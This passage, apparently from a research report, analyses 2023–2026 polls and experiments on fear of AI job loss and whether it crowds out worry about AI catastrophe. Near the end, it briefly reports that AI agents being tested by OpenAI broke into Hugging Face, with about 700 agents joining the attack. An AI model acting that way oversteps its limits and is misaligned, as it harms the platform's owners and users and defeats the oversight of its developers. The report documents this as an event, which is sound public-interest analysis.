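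Fear of losing work to AI may be counted under "jobs and the economy" in Echelon's surveys. If many voters had chosen that option only because AI wasn't listed, its share should have fallen when Echelon added AI. It barely changed, at 23% in February, 23% in June and 22% in July. Either few people had chosen it because of AI, or those who had still saw the issue more as a jobs problem than an AI problem. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, or how much of the concern about the economy was about AI.

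Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who made AI a priority therefore did not think extinction likely. Their main concern may have been jobs, but it could equally have been children, privacy or data centres.

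AI ranks much higher in a poll that asked about a longer period. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June 2026 that the research firm Public First had surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The gap between a third and 4% is probably due more to the questions than to nationality, since people can expect AI to become a serious problem by 2031 and still care more about this month's rent. "AI development" could also cover any worry from job loss to loss of control over AI.

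Outside the United States, there is less reason to think that job loss was the main fear about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 European Union survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, and more than 70% thought they improved productivity. In the same survey, 84% wanted AI at work to be managed carefully to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, although anxiety rose too. None of these figures ranks job loss against other harms, so it could still have been the leading fear in a particular country.

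### Was it the primary meaning of "AI risk"?

None of these pollsters asked people what they understood by "AI risk". Pew came closest, because its question used the word "risks" and let people decide what it meant. Most of those who answered wrote about something other than work, and the largest group thought AI would make people less capable or less connected to each other. On that evidence, job loss was not the main thing Americans understood by AI risk, at least in June 2025.

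By August 2025, permanent job loss was one of the most widely shared worries about AI in the United States, though the evidence that it was the most feared harm is weaker. More people worried about it (71%) than about the future of humankind (58%).

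## Who feared for jobs, and why did fear run ahead of job losses?

By 2026, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only about a quarter of workers feared that technology would make their own job obsolete. Fear grew most among young people, and Democrats were more afraid than Republicans. Fear ran ahead of measured job losses partly because people were thinking about the future, and partly because weak hiring worried even those who were unlikely to lose their jobs. Executives' warnings and news coverage probably added to the fear, though the evidence is thin.

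### The country, the household and one's own job

In a June 2026 Pew survey, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Earlier that month, 53% of adults told Ipsos they worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). A smaller share feared for their own jobs: 27% of workers told Gallup that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

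The three questions differ in more than whose job they concern. Pew asked what people expected, and someone who will have retired by 2046 can expect fewer jobs without worrying about it. Gallup surveyed only workers and asked about the near future. The household question covers more people. If 27% of workers fear for their own jobs, and couples don't influence each other's answers, about 47% of households with two workers include at least one worker who does. That alone could account for most of the difference between 27% and 53%.

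The gap between what people expect for the country and what they expect for themselves also appears when the same people are asked about both. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. American and British workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves.

Americans judge the economy in much the same way. In an October 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 68% called the national economy poor, but 59% said their family's finances were holding steady and another 12% said they were getting ahead, as KTNV reported. People know their own finances but learn about everyone else's from journalists, politicians and acquaintances. They may still be right about the country, since 28% said their families were falling behind, which could be reason enough to call an economy poor.

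Jacobs found that workers in Denmark, and especially in India, thought AI would be worse for them than for society, so people are not always more optimistic about themselves. The American gap must therefore owe something to conditions in the United States, or to what people hear about those conditions.

### Young people caught up with their elders

In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than middle-aged people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park's figures show that this gap had closed by 2026.

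| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2024 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

For the first time, a majority of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share of all adults who felt this way was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but over those three years it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

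Expecting job losses and worrying about AI don't always go together. Between 2024 and 2026, people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect fewer jobs but much less likely to be mainly concerned about AI. People over 65 were the most concerned and the least likely to expect job losses, so something other than work must explain much of their concern.

In Gallup's August 2026 poll, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 feared that their jobs would become obsolete, compared with 19% of older workers, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The younger group's share had risen by eight points in a year and by 24 points since 2017, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026).

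CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May and found that most people of all ages expected AI to reduce jobs, though younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this. CBS suggested that younger people were more familiar with the technology. Pew and CBS asked different questions, and their results differ mainly on which age group is the most pessimistic. The CBS result doesn't contradict the sharp rise that Pew found among the young.

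### Party, education and occupation

In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household. Fear differed little by education, age or gender, so the Democratic Party's greater appeal to graduates, which Reuters mentioned, can't explain much of the gap.

Who is president probably matters more. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked how concerned people are that those who want to work can't find jobs. In September 2024, under President Biden, 42% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats were very concerned, according to its *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). By April 2025, three months into President Trump's second term, the share had fallen to 28% among Republicans and risen to 54% among Democrats, though the job market had not changed in opposite directions for the two parties. This reversal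 also came before Dario Amodei's warning in May 2025.

Democrats and Republicans differ less in their concern about AI than in their concern about unemployment. In July 2026, 53% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, a gap of 8 points. The gap was 28 points for concern about people being unable to find jobs. Some of the Democrats' extra fear about AI and household jobs may therefore reflect a low opinion of the economy under Trump. Asking the household question again under a Democratic president would help show how much.

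Education once seemed to strongly affect who feared for jobs, but Gallup's figures by education are erratic. The figures for 2021 and 2023 come from Axios' *New office lingo* (2023), and the rest come from Sputnik and Astro Awani.

| Year | All workers who fear obsolescence | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| 2021 | 15% | 8% | 22% |
| 2023 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
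| 2026 | 27% | 29% | 25% |

Graduates' fear more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. Lydia Saad of Gallup called ChatGPT the "obvious catalyst", which makes sense for software that writes and summarises. But the swings before 2021 are hard to believe. On another question Gallup asked workers in 2017, 16% of non-graduates but only 5% of graduates expected their jobs to disappear within five years (Gallup), the reverse of the order in the table. The 2026 poll interviewed 1,200 adults, including people without jobs, so each education group probably contained only a few hundred workers, and a four-point difference between them means little. The safest conclusion is that graduates are no longer less afraid than other workers.

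Occupation seems to matter more. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This matches the AI exposure scores, which are higher for office work. However, the figures combine all four countries. Indian respondents seemed unusually worried about their own jobs, and 84% of them were white-collar, so part of the 11-point gap may come from differences between countries.

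Graduates can be both afraid and hopeful. According to Kelly Education, a survey by the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, found that nearly half of college-educated workers believed AI would help them in their job, compared with one in five workers with a high school education or less.

### How far ahead of the data?

If 27% of the roughly 163 million Americans with jobs feared obsolescence, about 44 million people had this fear. Employers attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI in the first seven months of 2026, just before the poll, according to Challenger. That is about 390 worried workers for every such cut. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has also risen slightly less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points), according to SIEPR.

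Only 1% of laid-off workers told Gallup that AI or automation was the main reason they lost their jobs, according to *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026). They may not have known if AI played a role, since an employer that reorganises a department around new software can call the change restructuring. A survey of laid-off employees can also miss freelancers like Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old writer in New Jersey, who told Reuters that she had lost her work writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI was partly responsible.

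None of this proves the fear wrong. The unemployment rate in 2026 can't refute a forecast that there will be fewer jobs by 2046. It is stronger evidence against the fears of workers who told Gallup they expected to become obsolete in the near future, but even they may not have meant being laid off. In the same poll, 24% feared being laid off and 33% feared a cut in their benefits. Slightly more workers feared obsolescence than layoffs, though the difference is too small to rank the two. Still, some may have imagined their jobs shrinking or losing value while they kept them.

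### Did the warnings frighten people?

People may have feared for their jobs because they believed executives who predicted a collapse. Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested a similar idea in March 2024, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were.

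On average, the dated warnings made readers slightly more worried, but only the 2060 warning had a statistically significant effect on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more believable. If so, people would tend to dismiss a forecast like Amodei's of one to five years.

The experiment shows that reading one short prediction doesn't easily frighten people, but it leaves open what a year of headlines might do. Its predictions also came from unnamed experts, and a worker at Amazon has more reason to take notice of a warning from Andy Jassy, who can cut her job.

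The timing of the polls also suggests that the warnings played only a modest role. In 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs, but the figure was already 64% in 2024, so most of these people were probably not new to that view. Gallup's measure of workers' fears was 20% in 2025, slightly lower than in 2023. If Gallup interviewed people that August, as it did in 2023 and 2026, they could already have heard about Amodei's forecast and Jassy's memo. Gallup's measure rose seven points the following year, after employers had begun to blame AI for large layoffs. In May 2026, for example, the software company Intuit said it would cut 17% of its staff, partly to concentrate on its AI work. Workers may have responded more to layoffs than to executives' predictions.

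### What news coverage can explain

Most people learn of such layoffs from the news. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) analysed the lessons about AI in 12,924 articles from 12 news sources, and found that North American coverage leaned towards caution. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the risks journalists cover differ from country to country. Such differences in coverage might help explain why Americans, unlike Indians, are gloomier about society than about themselves, but neither study measured what readers believed. Editors may also publish cautionary stories because their readers are already worried.

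Computing students surveyed for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were generally uneasy about AI, but not enough to change their studies. Their average score for anxiety about careers and displacement was 4.54 out of 7. One student had wanted to be a developer but mentioned news that large technology companies were replacing developers with AI. But the average score was only 2.61 for the statement that AI had put students off courses they had wanted to take.

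### A bad time to look for work

Layoff figures are a poor guide to how safe people feel, because workers' fear also depends on what would happen if they lost their jobs. By 2025, many Americans doubted that they could find another job. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 47% were not very or not at all confident that they could find a good job if they wanted one, up from 37% two years earlier (Fortune, 2025).

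In a CBS News poll, most workers felt at least somewhat secure in their jobs, but most Americans thought it would be difficult to find the kind of job they wanted. When comparing their area with five years before, four times as many people thought it had fewer good jobs as thought it had more.

Personal experience also fits the pattern by age better than executives' warnings do, because people of all ages could hear the warnings. Expectations of job loss rose most among people under 30, who are the most likely to be looking for a first job. The Stanford payroll study found the weakest employment among young workers in exposed occupations. In the Groundwork Collaborative's survey, unemployed people were more likely to say that AI was already harming their line of work. They may have seen AI's effects first-hand, or they may have been looking for a reason they couldn't find work.

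### More than a pay cheque

People can also fear losing things that labour statistics don't record, such as pride in a skill or the respect of colleagues. Jacobs asked workers what mattered to them in a job and grouped them by their top priority. Only 26% put pay and benefits first, while 33% chose purpose, learning or a contribution to society, 23% belonging and social contact, and 17% status. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

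The 26% is probably too low. Nearly a third of the workers Jacobs classified gave their top score to two or three priorities, and he assigned them to whichever of these was least common among workers. Someone who gave the highest possible score to both pay and purpose therefore counted as motivated by purpose. Even with this rule, pay was the most common priority in the United States, at 38%.

Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income would persuade workers to leave their jobs. About three-quarters would leave for their full current salary or less, but a fifth would refuse even 120% of it. This suggests that money would make up for most of what most people get from work. However, someone who would choose to retire early on a guaranteed income might still feel insulted to learn that a machine can do their job, even if they received the same income.

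Workers who valued status or community most were more worried about their own jobs, while those who worked mainly for pay were more worried about AI's effects on society. Dignity may therefore help explain why some people feel personally threatened, but not why far more people fear for the country than for themselves.

### Did fear of AI lower confidence in the job market?

In October 2026, 48% of Americans were very concerned that people who wanted to work couldn't find jobs, the highest share since Pew began asking five years earlier. About half were also very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Brown and Rothschild (2026) suggested in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that Americans' fear of what AI could do "may already be rattling their confidence in the labor market".

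The timing fits this explanation poorly. The share of adults concerned about finding work jumped most between January and September 2024, before the warnings of 2025. It rose from 31% to 40%, with increases in both parties. Between July and October 2026, it rose from 44% to 48%, while the share concerned about AI's role in the economy hardly changed, from 49% to about half.

Other worries grew much faster in those three months. The share of people very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 60% to 74%, according to Pew's July figures and *Pew survey finds energy costs troubling more Americans as economic ratings fall* (2026). *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported from the same October survey that only 22% were satisfied with the state of the nation. People that unhappy with the country may give a gloomy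 answer about almost any part of the economy.

People also faced a real problem, because employers were hiring few workers, even though weekly claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. In September, Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at 46%, close to the lowest figure the New York Fed has recorded. Their low confidence probably reflected mostly this weak hiring, and people could point to AI as an explanation.

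Fear of AI could still have made jobs harder to find. A worker who thinks AI may soon shrink her profession has good reason to stay in her job, which leaves one less vacancy for a graduate. To find out how often this happens, pollsters would have to survey the same people repeatedly and see whether their fear of AI rose before their confidence fell.

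## Does worry about jobs reduce worry about catastrophe?

Worry about jobs probably doesn't make people much less worried about catastrophe. Experiments have shown that news about extinction leaves people about as worried as before about AI's present harms, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether worry about jobs reduces worry about extinction. In American polls, concern about extinction did not clearly fall as more people came to expect job losses. The two subjects are more likely to compete for newspaper space and legislators' time than for public concern.

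### A limited supply of worry

Crowding out happens when attention to one harm reduces concern about another, or political effort to address it. For AI, the hypothesis is that someone who starts to fear for her job will worry less about machines escaping human control. It rests on the "finite pool of worry", an idea from psychology that people have limited emotional resources, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. The idea goes back at least to work by Linville and Fischer in 1991.

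In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), the psychologist Weber applied the idea to climate change while trying to explain why global warming did not scare people. She proposed making the danger feel concrete, perhaps by simulating its effects on the places where people live. But she warned that campaigners had to do this carefully, because more concern about warming could reduce concern about other risks.

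If worry is limited in this way, fear of job loss should displace fear of extinction more easily than the reverse, because people can experience a failed job search themselves but can only read about extinction.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared this idea with a related hypothesis, that people have limited attention. The study tracked what people in the United States, Italy and China said they were worried about and paying attention to, along with Twitter posts and news coverage. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Repeated surveys of a large group of Americans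 showed the same pattern.

Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, and only partly because people saw them as connected. Sisco, Weber and colleagues concluded that attention may be limited, but they found little evidence that worry is.

A British study reached a similar result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and in the second survey respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

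*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed on whether other worries reduce worry about the climate. Some of the studies it covers found that climate worry fell during the pandemic or wars. The review also suggests that pressing daily problems may weaken climate anxiety, especially among people who are already struggling. Similarly, a worker who has been laid off and is behind on the rent may stop thinking about extinction, even if a national survey finds no trade-off on average.

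Fear of AI catastrophe may also be easier to displace than fear of climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a fixed concern in Britain by 2020, after decades of news and campaigning. Most people had heard little about extinction from AI before 2023.

### Why fears about AI might reinforce each other

The rival view is that worrying about one danger from AI makes the others easier to believe. A virus and a warming climate have different causes, but AI that takes people's jobs and AI that escapes their control would come from the same companies and perhaps be the same software. Anyone who expects AI to do most office work within a few years must think it is very capable, and losing control of an AI is a serious danger only if it is very capable.

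In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This may be because frequent users had read more about AI, including the extinction warnings in the news that spring.

Distrust could also link the two fears. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A worker who believes these leaders would happily lay her off may also doubt they would keep a dangerous product off the market.

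Fear for jobs doesn't have to lead to fear of catastrophe, however. Someone can see AI as the latest labour-saving machine, like the power loom, and find talk of extinction absurd for that reason. Many Americans seem to hold something like this view. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with several statements about AI, without telling them who had made them. 54% agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would change jobs in the same way as earlier technologies. Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50% disagreed.

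Some people have both fears. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He could imagine self-driving trucks driving the interstate day and night. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that he also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said that "People relate to that".

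### What extinction headlines do to other worries

The best experimental evidence on whether worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Its three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, as critics had complained since 2023.

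| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Each experiment divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

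Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated only how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance, so the last column shows whether each result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

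| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
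| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harm, the changes for immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is reliably different from zero. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants, so it may have been chance. The increases are also small. The one reliable increase, 0.28 points, is only 7% of the scale's range.

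Together, these results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, and weak evidence that it makes them care slightly more. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

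People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd, since it's hard to see how biased decisions could matter as much as human extinction. Such ratings are a crude measure of what people care about. Some people may have given any serious harm a high score, or may not have taken the question about extinction literally.

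Separate ratings are also badly suited to finding a trade-off, because a participant could rate every harm nine out of ten without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks in the first two studies, but they based their published conclusion about distraction on the ratings. They also could not measure how people responded to months of coverage, since participants read only five headlines.

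### The experiment that is missing

The study's main limitation here is that Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms, not whether stories about jobs reduce concern about extinction. The answers could differ. The prospect of losing a salary next year might easily weaken someone's fear of an unfamiliar, remote danger, even if hearing about that danger does little to weaken a familiar fear.

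The article's public data could supply part of the answer. One group read about immediate harms, and everyone in Study 3 answered questions about existential risks, so a researcher could check whether that group rated extinction lower than the control group did. The article plots each group's ratings but doesn't report a test of this difference. The test would show the effect of stories about immediate harms in general, not about job loss in particular.

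No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of stories about AI and jobs. The nearest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, from June 2026, in which people answered questions before and after reading a packet of information about AI. It measured concern about losing control of AI and about AI replacing workers. But it was designed to test the effect of describing AI as though it were a person, so it varied the language and not the subject.

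A proper test would randomly assign people to read about one of several subjects:

- job losses that employers attribute to AI;
- AI systems that people can't control;
- both of these;
- job losses with another cause, such as a factory moving abroad;
- something unrelated.

The group that read about the factory would show whether any effect came from AI or just from thinking about unemployment. Participants would rate each danger, then divide a fixed budget between protecting workers and preventing loss of control. The researchers would need to ask again a few weeks later, because a headline's effect may fade in days. If the group that read about AI and jobs rated loss of control lower than the others did, worry about jobs would have reduced worry about loss of control. If that group gave the same rating but put more of the budget towards workers, their priorities would have changed but not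 their level of worry.

### Are the same people worried about both?

Without an experiment, the next best test is whether people who worry about jobs also worry about AI in other ways. YouGov (2026) made such a comparison using a poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May. About a quarter of Americans were very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, and these people were much more pessimistic about AI than the rest.

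| Worry about AI replacing jobs the family depends on | Pessimistic about AI's long-term effects |
|---|---|
| Very worried | 74% |
| Somewhat or slightly worried | 48% |
| Not worried at all | 35% |

This is the opposite of what we would expect if worry about jobs simply crowded out other worries, but it is little evidence about worry over catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to take her family's jobs has a reason to be pessimistic about its long-term effects even if she has never thought about extinction. Other characteristics could also lead people to give both answers. For example, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about these jobs, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes, and people who are short of money may well be gloomy about other things too.

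In the same poll, 71% thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's article doesn't break down that figure by how worried people were about jobs, which would be the most useful comparison, but it does break down both answers by age. Adults under 30 were especially worried about jobs, with 60% somewhat or very worried, but only 64% of them said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over.

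That could suggest that fear for jobs doesn't lead people to want a slowdown, but retired people can want AI slowed for reasons unrelated to work. The pattern by age also isn't consistent across polls. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older, Fortune reported. Neither poll shows whether the people who feared for their jobs were the ones who wanted AI slowed.

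### Did fear of catastrophe fall as fear for jobs rose?

The years 2025 and 2026 provide a rough natural test. If people have a limited capacity for worry about AI, fear of extinction or loss of control should have fallen as fear for jobs rose.

Fear for jobs rose, though apparently not until well into 2025. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 56% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities in April 2025, and 70% did in March 2026. Pew's and Gallup's figures also rose over roughly this period. Earlier, YouGov had found that the share of workers who feared for their own jobs or hours stayed at 34% or 35% in four surveys between July 2023 and 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in 2025.

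YouGov has also asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The first two figures below come from its own surveys, including YouGov (2023). The third comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the last from *Americans are increasingly likely to say AI will negatively affect society*, Longterm Wiki's summary of a YouGov article.

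| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| 2025 | 43% |

The only large fall in concern about extinction came before the job warnings of 2025, while YouGov's measure of workers' fears for their own jobs was flat. Fear for jobs can't easily explain that fall. People most likely thought less about extinction once the open letters of spring 2023 had left the news. Concern recovered in 2025, again with no change in YouGov's measure.

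The later trend is harder to tell because the question's wording changed. In March 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. That is close to the 43% of the year before, but people could have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so concern about AI alone may have fallen modestly.

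General unease about AI didn't change during this period. In March 2025, 47% of Americans chose "concerned" to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both figures were the same about a year later in YouGov's *AI* (2026). Over nearly the same months, the share who expected fewer jobs rose by 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls.

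A post on an online forum claimed that concern about loss of control halved. None of these polls shows a fall that large, even in concern about extinction, and none repeated a question about loss of control itself.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about extinction by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Democrats were more afraid than Republicans that someone in their household would lose a job to AI. Fear of extinction therefore grew most on the side of politics where fear for jobs was greater, which fits the idea that the two worries reinforce each other better than the idea that one crowds out the other. But liberals also had a new reason to distrust AI, since a president they opposed was resisting calls to slow it down.

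Other polls that month found even more people worried about human survival. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These figures don't show that concern rose from 43% to 73% in a year, because it takes much less to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than to be concerned that it will end the human race.

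Events in the summer of 2026 make the autumn polls a poor test of whether worry about jobs crowds out worry about catastrophe. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and Quinnipiac noted that its poll followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Even if worry about jobs reduced fear of losing control, these events could have raised that fear by more, hiding the effect.

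Even after the break-in, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than AI that nobody can control.

The period before July 2026 is a better test because it came before the break-in. During that period, more people expected job losses while concern about extinction stayed about level, though changes in the poll wording make this uncertain. This makes it unlikely that worry about jobs greatly reduces worry about catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, or one limited to people who lost work. To find such an effect, pollsters would have to follow the same people over time and compare those whose employers cut jobs with those whose employers did not.

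### Can people give both a high priority?

Americans seem to want the government to deal with both problems. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults rated both goals extremely or very important.

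Respondents were selective about which goals they considered important. Only about half gave high importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported human control and protecting workers, although 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only 54% of Republicans.

Quinnipiac found similarly broad support for safety rules, and 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked to choose among four statements about the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

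These answers show that concern for workers had not made people indifferent to controlling AI. But respondents could call both goals important without choosing between them, while governments have to decide what to do first. A voter who gives both goals a high priority might still be satisfied with a government that protected workers and did nothing about dangerous systems.

### Front pages and committee hearings

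Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, while worry about it did not. This should concern campaigners against catastrophic risk. Even if people can worry about any number of things, newspapers have limited space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. The public could stay just as worried about losing control of AI while journalists, donors and legislators spend their time on layoffs.

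Researchers have mostly debated whether worry about extinction takes attention from other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against such distraction in individuals, but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

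Britain limited the agenda of its November 2023 AI Safety Summit to the most dangerous uses of AI and to systems that might escape control. The organisers said they did not mean to play down mass automation, misinformation or bias, but thought existing national and international bodies could deal with those better. A summit about jobs could likewise leave dangerous uses and loss of control to other bodies without playing them down.

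President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, covered far more. It required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and also dealt with fraud, privacy, discrimination and the displacement of workers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once argued that talk of extinction was a distraction, later said he had been wrong. He cited the order as a case where campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophic risk had benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

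The order is only weak evidence about legislatures. A president can put many subjects into one document without finding a majority for each, while legislators often have to drop part of a bill to save the rest. Legislatures may also separate the subjects from the start, since a committee on employment usually handles layoffs and a committee on technology or commerce handles safety tests. In that case, layoffs and safety tests would compete less for hearings than for floor time and party leaders' attention.

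Fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe each compete more with the cost of living for voters' attention than with each other. In Echelon Insights' polls, far more voters named the cost of living as a top issue than named AI. More news about layoffs might draw attention away from extinction among the few voters who name AI, or it might make AI a political issue for voters who had never thought of it as one.

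## Do warnings about jobs move people to act more than warnings about extinction?

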